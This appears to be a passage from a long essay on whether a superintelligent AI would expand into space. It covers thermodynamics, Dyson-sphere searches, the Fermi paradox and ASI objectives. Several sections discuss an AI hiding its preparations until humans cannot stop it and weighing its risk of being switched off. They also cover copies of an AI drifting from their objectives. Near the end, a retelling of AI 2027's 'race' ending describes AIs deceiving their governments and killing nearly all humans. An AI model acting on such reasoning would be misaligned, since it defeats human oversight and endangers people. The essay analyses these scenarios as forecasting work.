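Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that most of the waiting would be pointless. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, did much of the early work on reversible computing. The three agree that erasing a bit pushes disorder, or entropy, into something else, but they object to the assumption that it has to go into the background radiation. The universe is full of things that aren't yet as disordered as they could be, and any of these can take the entropy instead.

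Take two identical blocks, one at 600 K and the other at 300 K, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting entropy into the colder block. It can continue until both blocks are at 450 K. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the blocks can hold:

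$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{k \ln 2}$$

Here *S* is their entropy at the start and *S*ₘₐₓ is their entropy at the end. For these blocks, *N* is about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula, so the AI could do the same amount of work now or in a trillion years.

Waiting would start to pay only when everything the AI controlled had reached the same temperature. It would then have to use the difference between its own matter and the sky. If its matter has heat capacity *C*, and its temperature in kelvins is *r* times that of the sky, the AI can erase at most

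$$N = \frac{C\,(r - 1 - \ln r)}{k \ln 2}$$

bits. With its matter at 300 K, it would get about 106 times as many from a sky at 0.03 K as from one at 3 K. An AI that had already used the difference at 3 K couldn't make up the loss later. Its matter would by then be as cold as the sky, and if it kept using each tiny new difference as it appeared, it would gain practically nothing.

Even at that stage, Bennett and colleagues see an alternative to sleeping. The AI could build a large insulated box around empty space and trap the radiation inside. As the sky cooled, a new box would hold colder radiation than the AI's older stores, and an engine could run on the difference. The AI could repeat this as long as it could find matter for more boxes. It therefore has an extra reason to take control of matter as the universe cools, including matter with no other use.

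This correction to the original argument seems right, but the rebuttal has its own uncertainties. Sandberg and colleagues had not set out a detailed model, so Bennett and colleagues had to build one, and their model treats the background radiation as infinite. They concede that both sides' conclusions might fail if the available radiation is limited. They also leave open how well anything could insulate a box over such periods.

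The dispute is about when an AI should use its resources. On both accounts, an AI that wants to do as much computing as possible should gather resources early.

An AI might still have reason to compute slowly. Bennett and colleagues point out that driving a computer forward causes something like friction, and that each step produces less entropy the longer it takes. An AI with little fuel but plenty of hardware and time could therefore get more done by slowing down. Signal delays would also be shorter relative to its thinking, so it could be physically larger.

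### Moving to colder places

An AI that didn't want to wait could look for somewhere that is already cold. In the outer Galaxy, the temperature of a solid object depends on starlight, which weakens with distance from the centre. Ćirković and Bradbury calculate that far from the centre, the amount of computing an AI can do per joule rises with the square root of its distance, so going four times as far out would double it. They suggest that advanced civilisations tend to migrate towards the rim of the Galaxy, where there are also fewer exploding stars.

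However, the density of the Galaxy's disc falls by nearly two thirds with every 10,000 light years from the centre. An AI that moved from 50,000 to 60,000 light years out would get about 10% more computing from each joule but would find little more than a third as much matter nearby. Dense clouds of gas can be as cold as 10 K and are closer, but they last only about a million years and tend to produce massive stars that later explode.

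The AI could get much of the benefit of cold without leaving the Solar System. An object at the Earth's distance from the Sun is at about 280 K, and at a hundred times that distance it would be at about 28 K. It would also receive a ten-thousandth as much sunlight there, so the AI would have to beam power to it or bring fuel.

Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilisations put efficient computing first, which they admit is their most controversial assumption. The rebuttal by Bennett and colleagues raises another problem, because if an AI can put entropy into any cold matter it controls, the temperature of its neighbourhood matters less than Landauer's formula suggests. Migration would also be an odd form of expansion, since the AI might travel tens of thousands of light years and take nothing from most of the stars it passed.

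### Keeping control of distant copies

An AI can't supervise a copy of itself at another star. If both think a million times faster than a person, the copy at Proxima Centauri will experience about 8.5 million years between asking a question and hearing the answer. It will have to act on its own judgement, which might change.

One danger is that probes sent out as harmless explorers might gradually pick up copying errors in their programming until some produced destructive offspring, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an account of a paper by the astronomer David Kipping. In Armstrong and Sandberg's summary, the economist Robin Hanson expects a species that spreads between the stars to evolve towards rapid expansion, with no concern for leaving anything useful behind. He reasons that colonists who paused to conserve resources would fall behind those who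 used everything on the next launch.

Ćirković thinks a galactic empire is more likely than a compact state to become a tyranny, because whoever controls the forces needed to run it would be tempted to use them at home. If the empire had to fight for territory, an arms race would use up much of the expected gain.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's argument depends on short hops. To cross the Galaxy in steps of ten light years, probes would have to copy themselves about 10,000 times in a row. If each copy had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious error, a line of descent would have a 63% chance of going wrong. But a civilisation could send its probes straight to their final destinations, or through one intermediate stop. With two rounds of copying, the chance would be 0.02%. They add that the builders could make the probes' programming unchangeable before launch.

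Even a small chance of error in each probe could produce many faulty ones, because the fleet might be so large. Their fleet for 99% of light speed has 165 billion probes, so a one in 10,000 chance of error would make 16 million of them faulty. The AI could reduce this risk by storing each probe's objective seven times and having the probe follow the majority. A probe would then be faulty only if at least four of its seven copies were wrong, and the chance of that happening in even one probe in the fleet would be about one in 1,700.

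That calculation assumes the errors are independent. A mistake in the original design would appear in all seven versions and in every probe. Even an exact copy of a mind could also change after it arrives. If a probe has to handle whatever it finds, it will have to learn, and it might come to understand its objective differently from the AI that sent it.

Two copies can become rivals even if neither has changed. If an AI wants the highest possible reading on its own reward counter, its copy will want a high reading on its own counter instead, and each would have a use for the other's energy. An AI that wants decimals of pi has less to fear from an identical copy, because neither cares which of them does the calculating. The same is true of an AI that wants a stable climate on Earth, provided its copy still takes "Earth" to mean our planet and not the one nearest to it. So an AI with a self-centred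 objective would have to edit its copies before sending them.

A superintelligence could also avoid sending minds into space. A machine that mines an asteroid and sends back metal might need no more intelligence than an ant, and Ivliev's small probes would do little besides observe and store archives. Simple machines can still make errors when copying themselves, but they would be less able to plan against their makers.

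If an AI distrusted every kind of probe, it could forbid expansion, but it might struggle to enforce the ban from home. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group could escape so fast that nobody would ever catch it. To prevent that, the authorities would have to get everywhere first, using "police probes" that only stopped others from settling. An AI that didn't want to use other star systems might therefore still fill the universe with its own machines. Armstrong and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to alien civilisations that fear one another, and conclude that taking the universe first always minimises the risk.

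That conclusion is too strong, because police probes are also distant copies and could go wrong in the same ways. If one undivided ASI controlled every launch site in the Solar System, nobody could escape. Its police probes might then be more dangerous than the aliens they were meant to keep out, so it could reasonably decide to send nothing. An ASI that shared the Solar System with rivals would have a much stronger reason to launch first.

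Distance also offers some protection. Sandberg and colleagues note that moving weapons between stars takes a lot of resources, whereas a defender can build up a large stock at home. A rebellious copy at Proxima Centauri would still be a serious threat, since an attack travelling at half the speed of light would arrive within a decade. Copies in the most distant galaxies within reach would be almost impossible to control, but the expansion of the universe would prevent them from ever coming back.

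## What the absence of visible alien expansion shows

If expansion takes as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, an alien superintelligence could have crossed the Galaxy long ago. Astronomers have looked for signs of such expansion and found none.

Suppose that civilisations which build ASIs are common, that their ASIs usually expand, that we could recognise the results, and that there has been time for the light to reach us. We should then see alien expansion in the sky. We don't, so at least one of those suppositions is false. Which one it is matters a great deal for predicting what an ASI built on Earth would do:

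| What is false | What is out there | What we could infer about an ASI built on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Such civilisations are common | Few or none besides us | Nothing |
| Their ASIs usually expand | Many ASIs that stayed at home | It would probably stay at home too |
| We could recognise the results | Small probes, or machines that use little energy | It might expand quietly |
| The light has had time to arrive | ASIs that are expanding far away | It would probably expand |

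### How far silence supports staying at home

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that every ASI stays at home and a 50% chance that ASIs usually expand. Suppose we also think there is a 50% chance that nobody else in our part of the universe has ever built one. If these questions are independent, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. In three of them, the sky is certain to look empty. In the fourth, other ASIs exist and expand, but we might still give a 5% chance to seeing nothing, because they could be hard to notice or their light might not have reached us yet.

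An empty sky cuts the probability of the fourth combination from 25% to 1.25%. The other three are still equally likely, so each rises to about 33%. Two of them involve staying at home, so the probability of that rises from 50% to 66%, as does the probability that we are alone.

In general, let *h* be the starting probability that every ASI stays at home, *r* the probability that nobody else has built one, and *m* the probability of missing ASIs that do expand. Then

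$$P(\text{home} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,[\,r + (1-r)\,m\,]}$$

With *m* at 5%, the results are:

| Chance that nobody else has built an ASI | Staying at home, if we start at 50% | Staying at home, if we start at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 47% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% |

The absence of visible alien expansion is strong evidence that ASIs do not expand into space if we are sure that the universe is full of civilisations, but almost no evidence if we are nearly sure that we are alone.

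### Searches for waste heat

An ASI that ran on starlight would have to release the energy after using it, or its machines would overheat. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a civilisation which surrounded its star with collectors would therefore glow in the infrared. Astronomers call such a set of collectors a Dyson sphere, even if it isn't a solid shell. Collectors at about room temperature would glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. NASA's WISE space telescope mapped the whole sky at similar wavelengths in 2010.

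In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues used the WISE data to check about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared that a civilisation could be turning more than 50% of their starlight into waste heat, but dust warmed by newborn stars produces the same glow. In Penn State's *Search for advanced civilizations beyond Earth finds nothing obvious*, Wright concludes that galaxy-wide civilisations either don't exist or don't yet use enough energy for us to recognise them.

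A search that finds nothing sets an upper limit on how common civilisations of the kind it looked for can be. If a fraction *f* of galaxies contained a civilisation that uses more than 85% of the starlight, the chance of finding none in a sample of *N* galaxies would be about e^(−*fN*), which falls to 5% when *fN* is 3. For a sample of about 100,000 galaxies, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies have such a civilisation.

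In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) looked for much smaller swarms in only 129 galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm dims the visible starlight by as much energy as it adds to the infrared, so modelling the whole spectrum can reveal both effects. They tested the method on 1,419 versions of the galaxies, some with artificial swarms added and others serving as controls. In galaxies that had stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that used as little as 4 or 5% of the light.

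None of the 129 real galaxies showed signs of a swarm. Because the sample is small, Curtis and colleagues can conclude only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that use a quarter of their starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) searched about 20,000 galaxies and reported limits of 1.7 to 2.9% of starlight. Curtis and colleagues criticise that search for excluding galaxies whose infrared colours resembled those of starbursts or active black holes, because a galaxy full of alien machines might have similar colours.

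Radio searches give a stricter limit, though only on broadcasting. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), at most one in a million moderately large galaxies gives off artificial radio waves with a power comparable to that of all its stars. But an ASI might have no reason to use so much energy on radio.

All these limits are much more informative about ASIs with open-ended objectives than about those with modest ones. An ASI that used whole stars to calculate decimals of pi would stand out once it had spread through a galaxy. When taking resources had a serious enough downside, the same ASI used only one part in 22 million of its star's light. No infrared survey would detect that, or Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes. Light from a galaxy 100 million light years away left it 100 million years ago, so we couldn't see anything that an ASI had done there since.

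### The Hephaistos candidates

A search of nearby stars could find an ASI that had enclosed one star and gone no further. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. The team kept about 320,000 that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths, then compared these with 220,745 models of a star inside a partial Dyson sphere. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. After the team removed stars in dusty nebulae, weak detections and visible overlaps with other objects, seven remained, all of them red dwarfs.

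Young stars often have dusty discs that would explain such a glow, but Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found no sign of youth in the candidates whose spectra they had. The better explanation was that the glow came from something else. WISE's images are so blurred at these wavelengths that a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star would merge with it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven within weeks of their publication, and later work has found more evidence of the same problem:

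| Candidate | What astronomers found |
|---|---|
| G | A galaxy with an active black hole, about 5 arcseconds from the star |
| D and E | A dusty galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star |
| B and C | Strong evidence of a background object |
| A | A radio source that suggests a background galaxy |
| F | Marginal evidence of a background object |

In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to separate the stars D and E from the galaxies behind them. A Dyson sphere around either star would appear less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so the infrared light couldn't be coming from one.

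The original team had considered such coincidences and thought they would account for a few candidates at most. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a sufficiently bright galaxy close behind them. They applied this rate only to the stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, roughly 200,000 by Zackrisson and colleagues' count, which would give two or three coincidences. But a galaxy behind a star could be the reason WISE detected it at those wavelengths. Applied to all 5 million stars, the same rate gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, since other checks would have caught some of these coincidences, but they think faint dusty galaxies could well explain all seven candidates.

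The project has since added three more candidates. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found marginal evidence of a background object for two of them and none for the third, called I. This is weak evidence for a Dyson sphere around I, because the same archival checks had found nothing behind D.

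### One exception would be enough

To explain the silence by saying that ASIs stay at home, we need nearly all of them to do so. Suppose *N* civilisations have each built an ASI, and each ASI independently has a chance *q* of expanding. For there to be at least an even chance that none has expanded,

$$(1-q)^N \ge \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad q \lesssim \frac{0.69}{N}.$$

If a million civilisations each built an ASI, each ASI could have at most about a one in 1.4 million chance of expanding for there to be an even chance that none did. It may therefore be reasonable to start with a probability of 5% or lower that all of them stay at home, even if we think a typical ASI would stay.

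The exception could be in another galaxy. Centauri Dreams reports Kipping's calculation that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would already have filled half the universe if one in 240,000 galaxies had produced them. If they travelled close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

This objection is strong against explanations that depend on motives. Popov's rational advisers, Rees and Livio's contemplative machines and Smart's migrants to inner space would each have to be almost universal to explain the absence of visible expansion, but ASIs built by different species could have very different objectives. The objection is weaker if all ASIs face the same obstacle. For example, if no machine could survive a journey between stars, all ASIs would stay in their own systems, whatever their objectives.

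Griffith and colleagues doubt that travelling between stars is harder than building a Dyson sphere. Our most distant probes have covered about one part in a few thousand of the distance to the nearest star, while our solar panels would cover about one part in 10¹⁷ of a sphere around the Sun. If interstellar travel were nevertheless impossible, ASIs with open-ended objectives would be limited to one star each, and astronomers would do better to look for Dyson spheres in our own Galaxy.

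### Why early observers might see an empty sky

Robin Hanson and colleagues offer an explanation in which expansion is common and we still see nothing. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they divide aliens into "loud" ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, and "quiet" ones, which don't do all three. Their model covers a simple kind of loud alien that they call "grabby". It has three parameters:

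- Speed: how fast grabby civilisations expand.
- Rate: how often new ones appear.
- Power: how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time.

If evolution must pass *n* very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a civilisation, the chance of completing them all by time *t* rises roughly as *tⁿ*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing a civilisation. Many red dwarfs will shine for trillions of years, so if their planets are habitable, most civilisations should appear far in the future. Humans, who appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, would then be surprisingly early.

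Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing that expanding, or "grabby", civilisations eventually fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they control. A civilisation like ours can therefore appear only before they reach its region, however long its star would have lasted.

The empty sky follows if they expand quickly. Suppose one sets out from a distance of *D* light years at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, and ignore the expansion of the universe. The first light from its departure reaches us after *D* years, and the civilisation itself after *D*/*v* years. The time during which we could see it coming is

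$$\frac{D}{v} - D = D\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right).$$

From a billion light years away, this gives:

| Speed | Years before arrival when we could see it |
|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 9 billion |
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion |
| 99% of light speed | 10 million |

If a civilisation expanded towards us at 99% of light speed, we would see no sign of it for 99% of the time between its departure and its arrival. By the time most observers could see such a civilisation, it would almost have reached them.

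Hanson and colleagues estimate that "grabby" civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Their model assumes that the chance of such a civilisation appearing rises as a power of time. They set that power from the history of life on Earth, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that our date is typical, and the speed at which they expand from the fact that we see none. Since the model uses their absence to set the speed, that absence can't also count as a successful prediction. The premise that humans are early is also open to question, because radiation and particles from red dwarfs might strip nearby planets of their atmospheres. Most of these long-lived stars would then be unsuitable for life, and humans wouldn't be so early.

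If the model is roughly right, the chance of missing expanding ASIs is far higher than the 5% assumed earlier. If it is 90%, even someone who was 99% sure that others had built ASIs, and who thought it 50% likely that ASIs stay at home, would raise that 50% only to 53% after seeing no expansion. The lack of visible expansion would then be almost no evidence about an ASI's objectives.

Kipping is less willing to accept that we happen to live in a part of the universe nobody has reached. In his model, a slight increase in the rate at which expanding probes appear takes the universe from half full to almost full. He considers the reply that observers can exist only in the empty parts. But a universe that rarely produces expanding probes might also rarely produce observers like us, which would make our existence surprising. How to weigh these points depends on disputed questions about reasoning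 from one's own existence.

The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there could be. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, then for our Galaxy to have had even one other quiet civilisation, only about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations could turn grabby. If a larger share do, ours has probably been the only civilisation in the Galaxy.

### We may simply be alone

Estimates of the number of civilisations usually start from the Drake equation:

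$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

The Drake equation multiplies the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of planets on which life, intelligence and detectable technology appear, and the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable. People often use a single best guess for each factor, get a large number of civilisations, and then wonder why we haven't seen any.

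Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that this hides how little we know. Suppose we think the chance of a star producing a civilisation is between one in a million and one in 10 million billion, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. The average chance is about 4 in 100 million, so for 100 billion stars we would expect about 4,300 civilisations. Yet there is a 50% chance that the true figure is below one in 100 billion, in which case we would expect less than one civilisation. The average is high only because a few optimistic possibilities involve enormous numbers of civilisations.

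*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) reports that when Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew values at random from published estimates, we were alone in the Galaxy in about 30% of cases. The figure was higher when they used their own, wider ranges. So even before we look for aliens, there is a substantial chance that there are none to find, and seeing none shouldn't greatly surprise us.

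De Visscher used a similar method to compare biological and artificial intelligence, and got a 36% chance that the Galaxy contained neither in detectable form. When he assumed that life was much less likely to begin, the chance rose to about 95%. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely life is to begin, which has nothing to do with what an ASI would want. If we are alone because life rarely begins, the absence of visible aliens is not evidence that an ASI would stay on Earth.

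### Whether AI explains the silence

The astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested that AI is the reason we see no alien civilisations. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) describes his hypothesis that AI develops much faster than the technology for living on other planets. A civilisation might use AI in weapons and start a nuclear war, or lose control of a superintelligence, while it still lived on only one planet. Garrett suggests that technical civilisations might last only 100 to 200 years.

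Such short lives would explain why we hear no radio signals. If a new civilisation appeared in the Galaxy every thousand years and lasted for 200, there would usually be none to hear. But self-copying probes could keep spreading after their makers died, so past civilisations matter too. Over the Galaxy's 10 billion years there would have been 10 million civilisations. For an even chance that none of their AIs had expanded into space, each AI could have had no more than about a one in 14 million chance of doing so.

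Whatever prevents visible civilisations is usually called the Great Filter, a term from Hanson. Ivliev describes it as one or more very improbable steps between lifeless matter and a long-lived, expanding civilisation. An ASI that killed its makers and then settled the Galaxy would have got through all those steps, so it couldn't explain why we see no alien civilisations.

Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, makes a related objection in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. He finds it contrived to suppose that AIs are aggressive enough to destroy their makers but lose all interest in expanding. He thinks it more plausible that either the disaster always destroys the AI too or we are the first in the Galaxy to get this far. He prefers the second explanation because of growing evidence that the Earth is unusual.

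Garrett recognises that machines would be well suited to space and might spread through the Galaxy. He takes the lack of any sign of them as further evidence that something stops civilisations early. His hypothesis therefore works best if AIs usually die with their makers. This could happen if an AI helped to start a war while it still relied on people to run its power stations and chip factories. A reader of Walton's essay suggested another case, in which an AI is clever enough to destroy its makers but then makes fatal mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

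Both of these AIs would fall well short of superintelligence. An ASI that planned to get rid of its makers would presumably secure its own power supply and factories first. If Garrett is right, we may see no alien expansion because civilisations rarely survive long enough to build an ASI that can sustain itself, and we would still have no example of what such an ASI does once built.

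## Predicting whether, when and how far an ASI would expand

Since there is no ASI to observe, we have to predict its behaviour from what it is likely to want. It helps to ask separately whether it would expand at all, when it would start, how much it would take and how visible it would be. Ivliev's small probes, for example, would travel far but be almost invisible, whereas an ASI that surrounded only the Sun would be visible from nearby stars even though it had barely expanded.

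The table gives rough answers for five kinds of objective. It assumes that the AI has no rivals and doesn't mind taking things.

| Objective | Does it expand? | When does it start? | How much does it take? | How visible is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable and Earth-bound, such as a steady climate until 2100 | Perhaps as far as a sunshade | When the Earth's own materials aren't enough | An asteroid or two | Hardly at all from other stars |
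| One virtual world that is good enough | Only for spares and protection | When it needs to guard against asteroids or an ageing Sun | A reactor's output, plus the spares | Hardly at all |
| As many virtual worlds as possible | Yes | Once it can launch safely | Every star it can reach | Very, unless it saves the energy for later |
| Decimals of pi, or another open-ended objective | Yes | Once it can launch safely | Every star it can reach | Very, unless it saves the energy for later |
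| A mixture with at least one open-ended objective | Yes | Once more energy is worth more to it than further work at home | Nearly everything | Hardly at all to begin with, then very |

An AI that wants many virtual worlds would make the same choices about whether, when and how far to expand as one that wants decimals of pi, so an astronomer at another star couldn't tell which of them had taken the Sun. A strong enough dislike of taking resources would stop either from expanding.

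### Hurrying and waiting

The starting date is probably the hardest of the four to predict. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an ASI would hide its preparations until people could no longer stop it, and that it would prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a hundred years. Bostrom's reasoning about delay instead supports waiting, even for millions of years, if that makes success slightly more likely, because the delay itself loses very little.

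Both could be right at different times. Suppose that while people can still interfere, there is a 1% chance each year that they switch the AI off or build a rival. Waiting ten years would lower its chance of success by almost a tenth, so it would wait only if using that time to test its probes were worth more than that. Once the AI is secure, the yearly risk might be one in a million, and a thousand years of testing would lower its chance of success by only a thousandth.

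An ASI might secure itself quickly but be in no hurry to reach other stars. If it stayed home for a century, we would learn very little about whether it would eventually leave. It might also send some machines into orbit or to the Moon early, because they would be harder to switch off there.

### How likely is an open-ended objective?

Whether an AI with many objectives expands depends largely on whether at least one of them is open-ended. If Anyone Builds It claims that this becomes more likely as an AI's goals become messier and more complicated. Suppose that an AI has *n* objectives and that each independently has a 5% chance of being open-ended. The chance that at least one is open-ended is

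$$P = 1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 64% for 20 objectives and 99.4% for 100.

This assumes that the objectives are independent, which is doubtful if a single training process formed them all. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that training makes every objective satiable, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance of being open-ended. Any one objective still has a 5% chance of being open-ended, but now

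$$P = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.9^n)$$

| Number of objectives | Independent | With a 50% chance that training makes them all satiable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |
| 10 million | practically 100% | 50% |

In the last column, the chance can't exceed 50%, however many objectives there are. If the objectives were either all open-ended or all satiable, it would stay at 5%.

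There are several reasons to expect some correlation. If developers heavily discount later rewards in training, all of an AI's objectives may become short-sighted. Developers can also train a whole character into a model at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027 (2025), describe a common technique for this. Developers give a model a description of a helpful, honest assistant, collect what it writes, and then train it on that writing without the description. The model then behaves as if it were still being given the description. If the description were of someone content with modest results, that trait might limit every objective the model had.

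The same process could make all the objectives open-ended, for example if developers rewarded a model for continuing as long as it could still improve something. In that case, 5% would be far too low even for a single objective.

The calculation that treats objectives as independent also depends on how we count them. "A healthy Earth" might be one objective or a hundred, with separate ones for forests, rivers, coral reefs and so on. The AI would behave the same way under either description, yet the calculation would give 5% for the first and 99.4% for the second. So the 99.4% means little unless we have some reason to think the objectives arose separately.

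Complicated goals might also include scruples about taking resources. If each of 100 preferences independently had a 5% chance of being a dislike of taking resources, there would be a 99.4% chance of at least one such dislike. These dislikes would add up, because each would apply to every unit the AI took, whereas the AI can often spend a unit on only one objective. But 5% is probably too high, because there are many ways to want more resources and few ways to want to take less.

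An agent with an open-ended objective might also not devote more of its wealth to that objective as it grew richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people might reach a very good future, argues that if anyone deliberately decides how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. But the world's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, although their wealth of about $16 trillion could earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. The essay treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous.

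Perhaps the billionaires' selfish wishes never run out. Forethought suggests that rich people in the future might collect galaxies or want ever more shrines to themselves. An ASI that maximised a sum would follow the allocation rule more strictly than any billionaire, but an ASI with messier motives might not.

### Competition between ASIs

If there are many ASIs, the few that expand could end up with most of the resources. Suppose 1,000 ASIs start with equal resources, and 999 don't expand while one increases its resources by 1% a year. After about 700 years, that one would own more than all the others combined. So even if we correctly predict that a typical ASI wouldn't expand, we could be wrong about what happens to most of the matter within reach.

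Forethought describes a similar process among people. Those who care about the distant future save and invest more, so they can gain a larger share of the world's wealth without persuading or forcing anyone. But this takes time, and it might never get far if a few powerful groups made the most important decisions early and nobody could reverse them.

Copying could make the competition much faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can reproduce as quickly as hardware becomes available, so population changes that take humans centuries might take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. If nothing limited copying, the minds might multiply until each earned only enough to keep itself running, as in Hutter's virtual society. Their need for resources would then be effectively insatiable.

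A small group of ASIs might prevent this by agreeing to divide the available resources and keep everyone else out. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that the group's members would oppose the creation of new superintelligences, because each newcomer would want a share.

### Bargains between ASIs

Suppose that one ASI wants a stable climate on Earth and an equally strong one wants decimals of pi. If they go to war, each has a 50% chance of winning everything, but the war destroys a tenth of the available energy. They could instead agree that the climate AI gets the Earth and its sunlight while the pi AI gets everything else in the Solar System. The table compares this with a dispute between two AIs that both want as much energy as possible, one for decimals of pi and the other for decimals of *e*:

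| The two AIs | What they can expect from war | What they get from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and pi | Climate: a 50% chance of the Earth, if it survives. Pi: 45% of the energy on average. | Climate: the Earth. Pi: more than 99.9999999% of the energy. |
| Pi and *e* | 45% of the energy each, on average | 50% of the energy each |

The climate AI and the pi AI each get about twice as much from the deal as they could expect from fighting. When the pi AI and the *e* AI make a deal, they save only what a war would have destroyed. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues more generally that agents with different values may expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

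In Forethought's larger version of this bargain, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets a future that is close to the best possible by its own standards. Groups can also gain from trade if they differ in patience or in willingness to take risks.

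Agents with similar objectives can have less to gain from trading with each other than agents with different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Either would probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with the other. There are exceptions. For example, an ASI that wanted happy minds and an ASI that wanted wise ones could share their computers and run minds that were both.

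A bargain like the one between the climate AI and the pi AI wouldn't reduce expansion, because the pi AI would take the Sun and then other stars while the climate AI stayed on Earth and kept it in good order.

Several things could prevent such a deal or undo it later. Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which people and digital minds both do very well, but harder to ensure that neither side tramples the other once circumstances change. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, though they recognise that designing minds to consent may be wrong.

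Forethought is more hopeful about trust, because superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible, but it is very worried about threats. The pi AI could threaten to ruin the Earth's climate unless the climate AI handed over its share of the asteroids. Whether or not the climate AI gave in, it would be worse off than if the pi AI had never existed. A legal system might ban threats, but Forethought doubts that every party would accept such a system and thinks it might not last.

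Under majority rule, the majority might ban something that a minority values far more than anything else. Power might also be so concentrated before the bargaining starts that most parties have nothing to offer. People could easily be in that position. Two ASIs that fear each other have a reason to bargain, but neither has the same reason to include anyone who can't threaten or help it.

### The "race" ending of AI 2027

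AI 2027 imagines a deal of this kind. In its "race" ending, an American company builds an AI called Agent-4, which has conflicting drives, including strong ones to learn, grow and produce impressive research. Agent-4 can't settle which of these are its real goals, so it designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats.

A Chinese AI has somewhat different goals. In 2029 the two AIs persuade their governments to replace them both with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs. Each side replaces its own machines gradually. If one side broke the agreement after replacing 30% of its machines, it would have to fight those machines as well as the other side.

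Consensus-1 then waits longer than most people would before turning on humanity, because each delay makes it more certain to win. It fills special economic zones, and later much of the ocean, with robots and factories. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and stores scans of the victims' brains. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material to form rings of satellites around the Sun, and has covered the Earth with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. In AI 2027's shorter summary of the ending, the AI also launches von Neumann probes.

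The result is both outward expansion and an optimised Earth. There is little sign of a retreat into virtual worlds, since the brain scans are in storage and the data centres are used for research. The AI divides its resources much as an agent would if it had one open-ended objective and several that could be fully satisfied. Consensus-1 satisfies Agent-4's drives for approval with bioengineered, human-like creatures that sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything, and it uses the Solar System to satisfy the drives to grow and do research.

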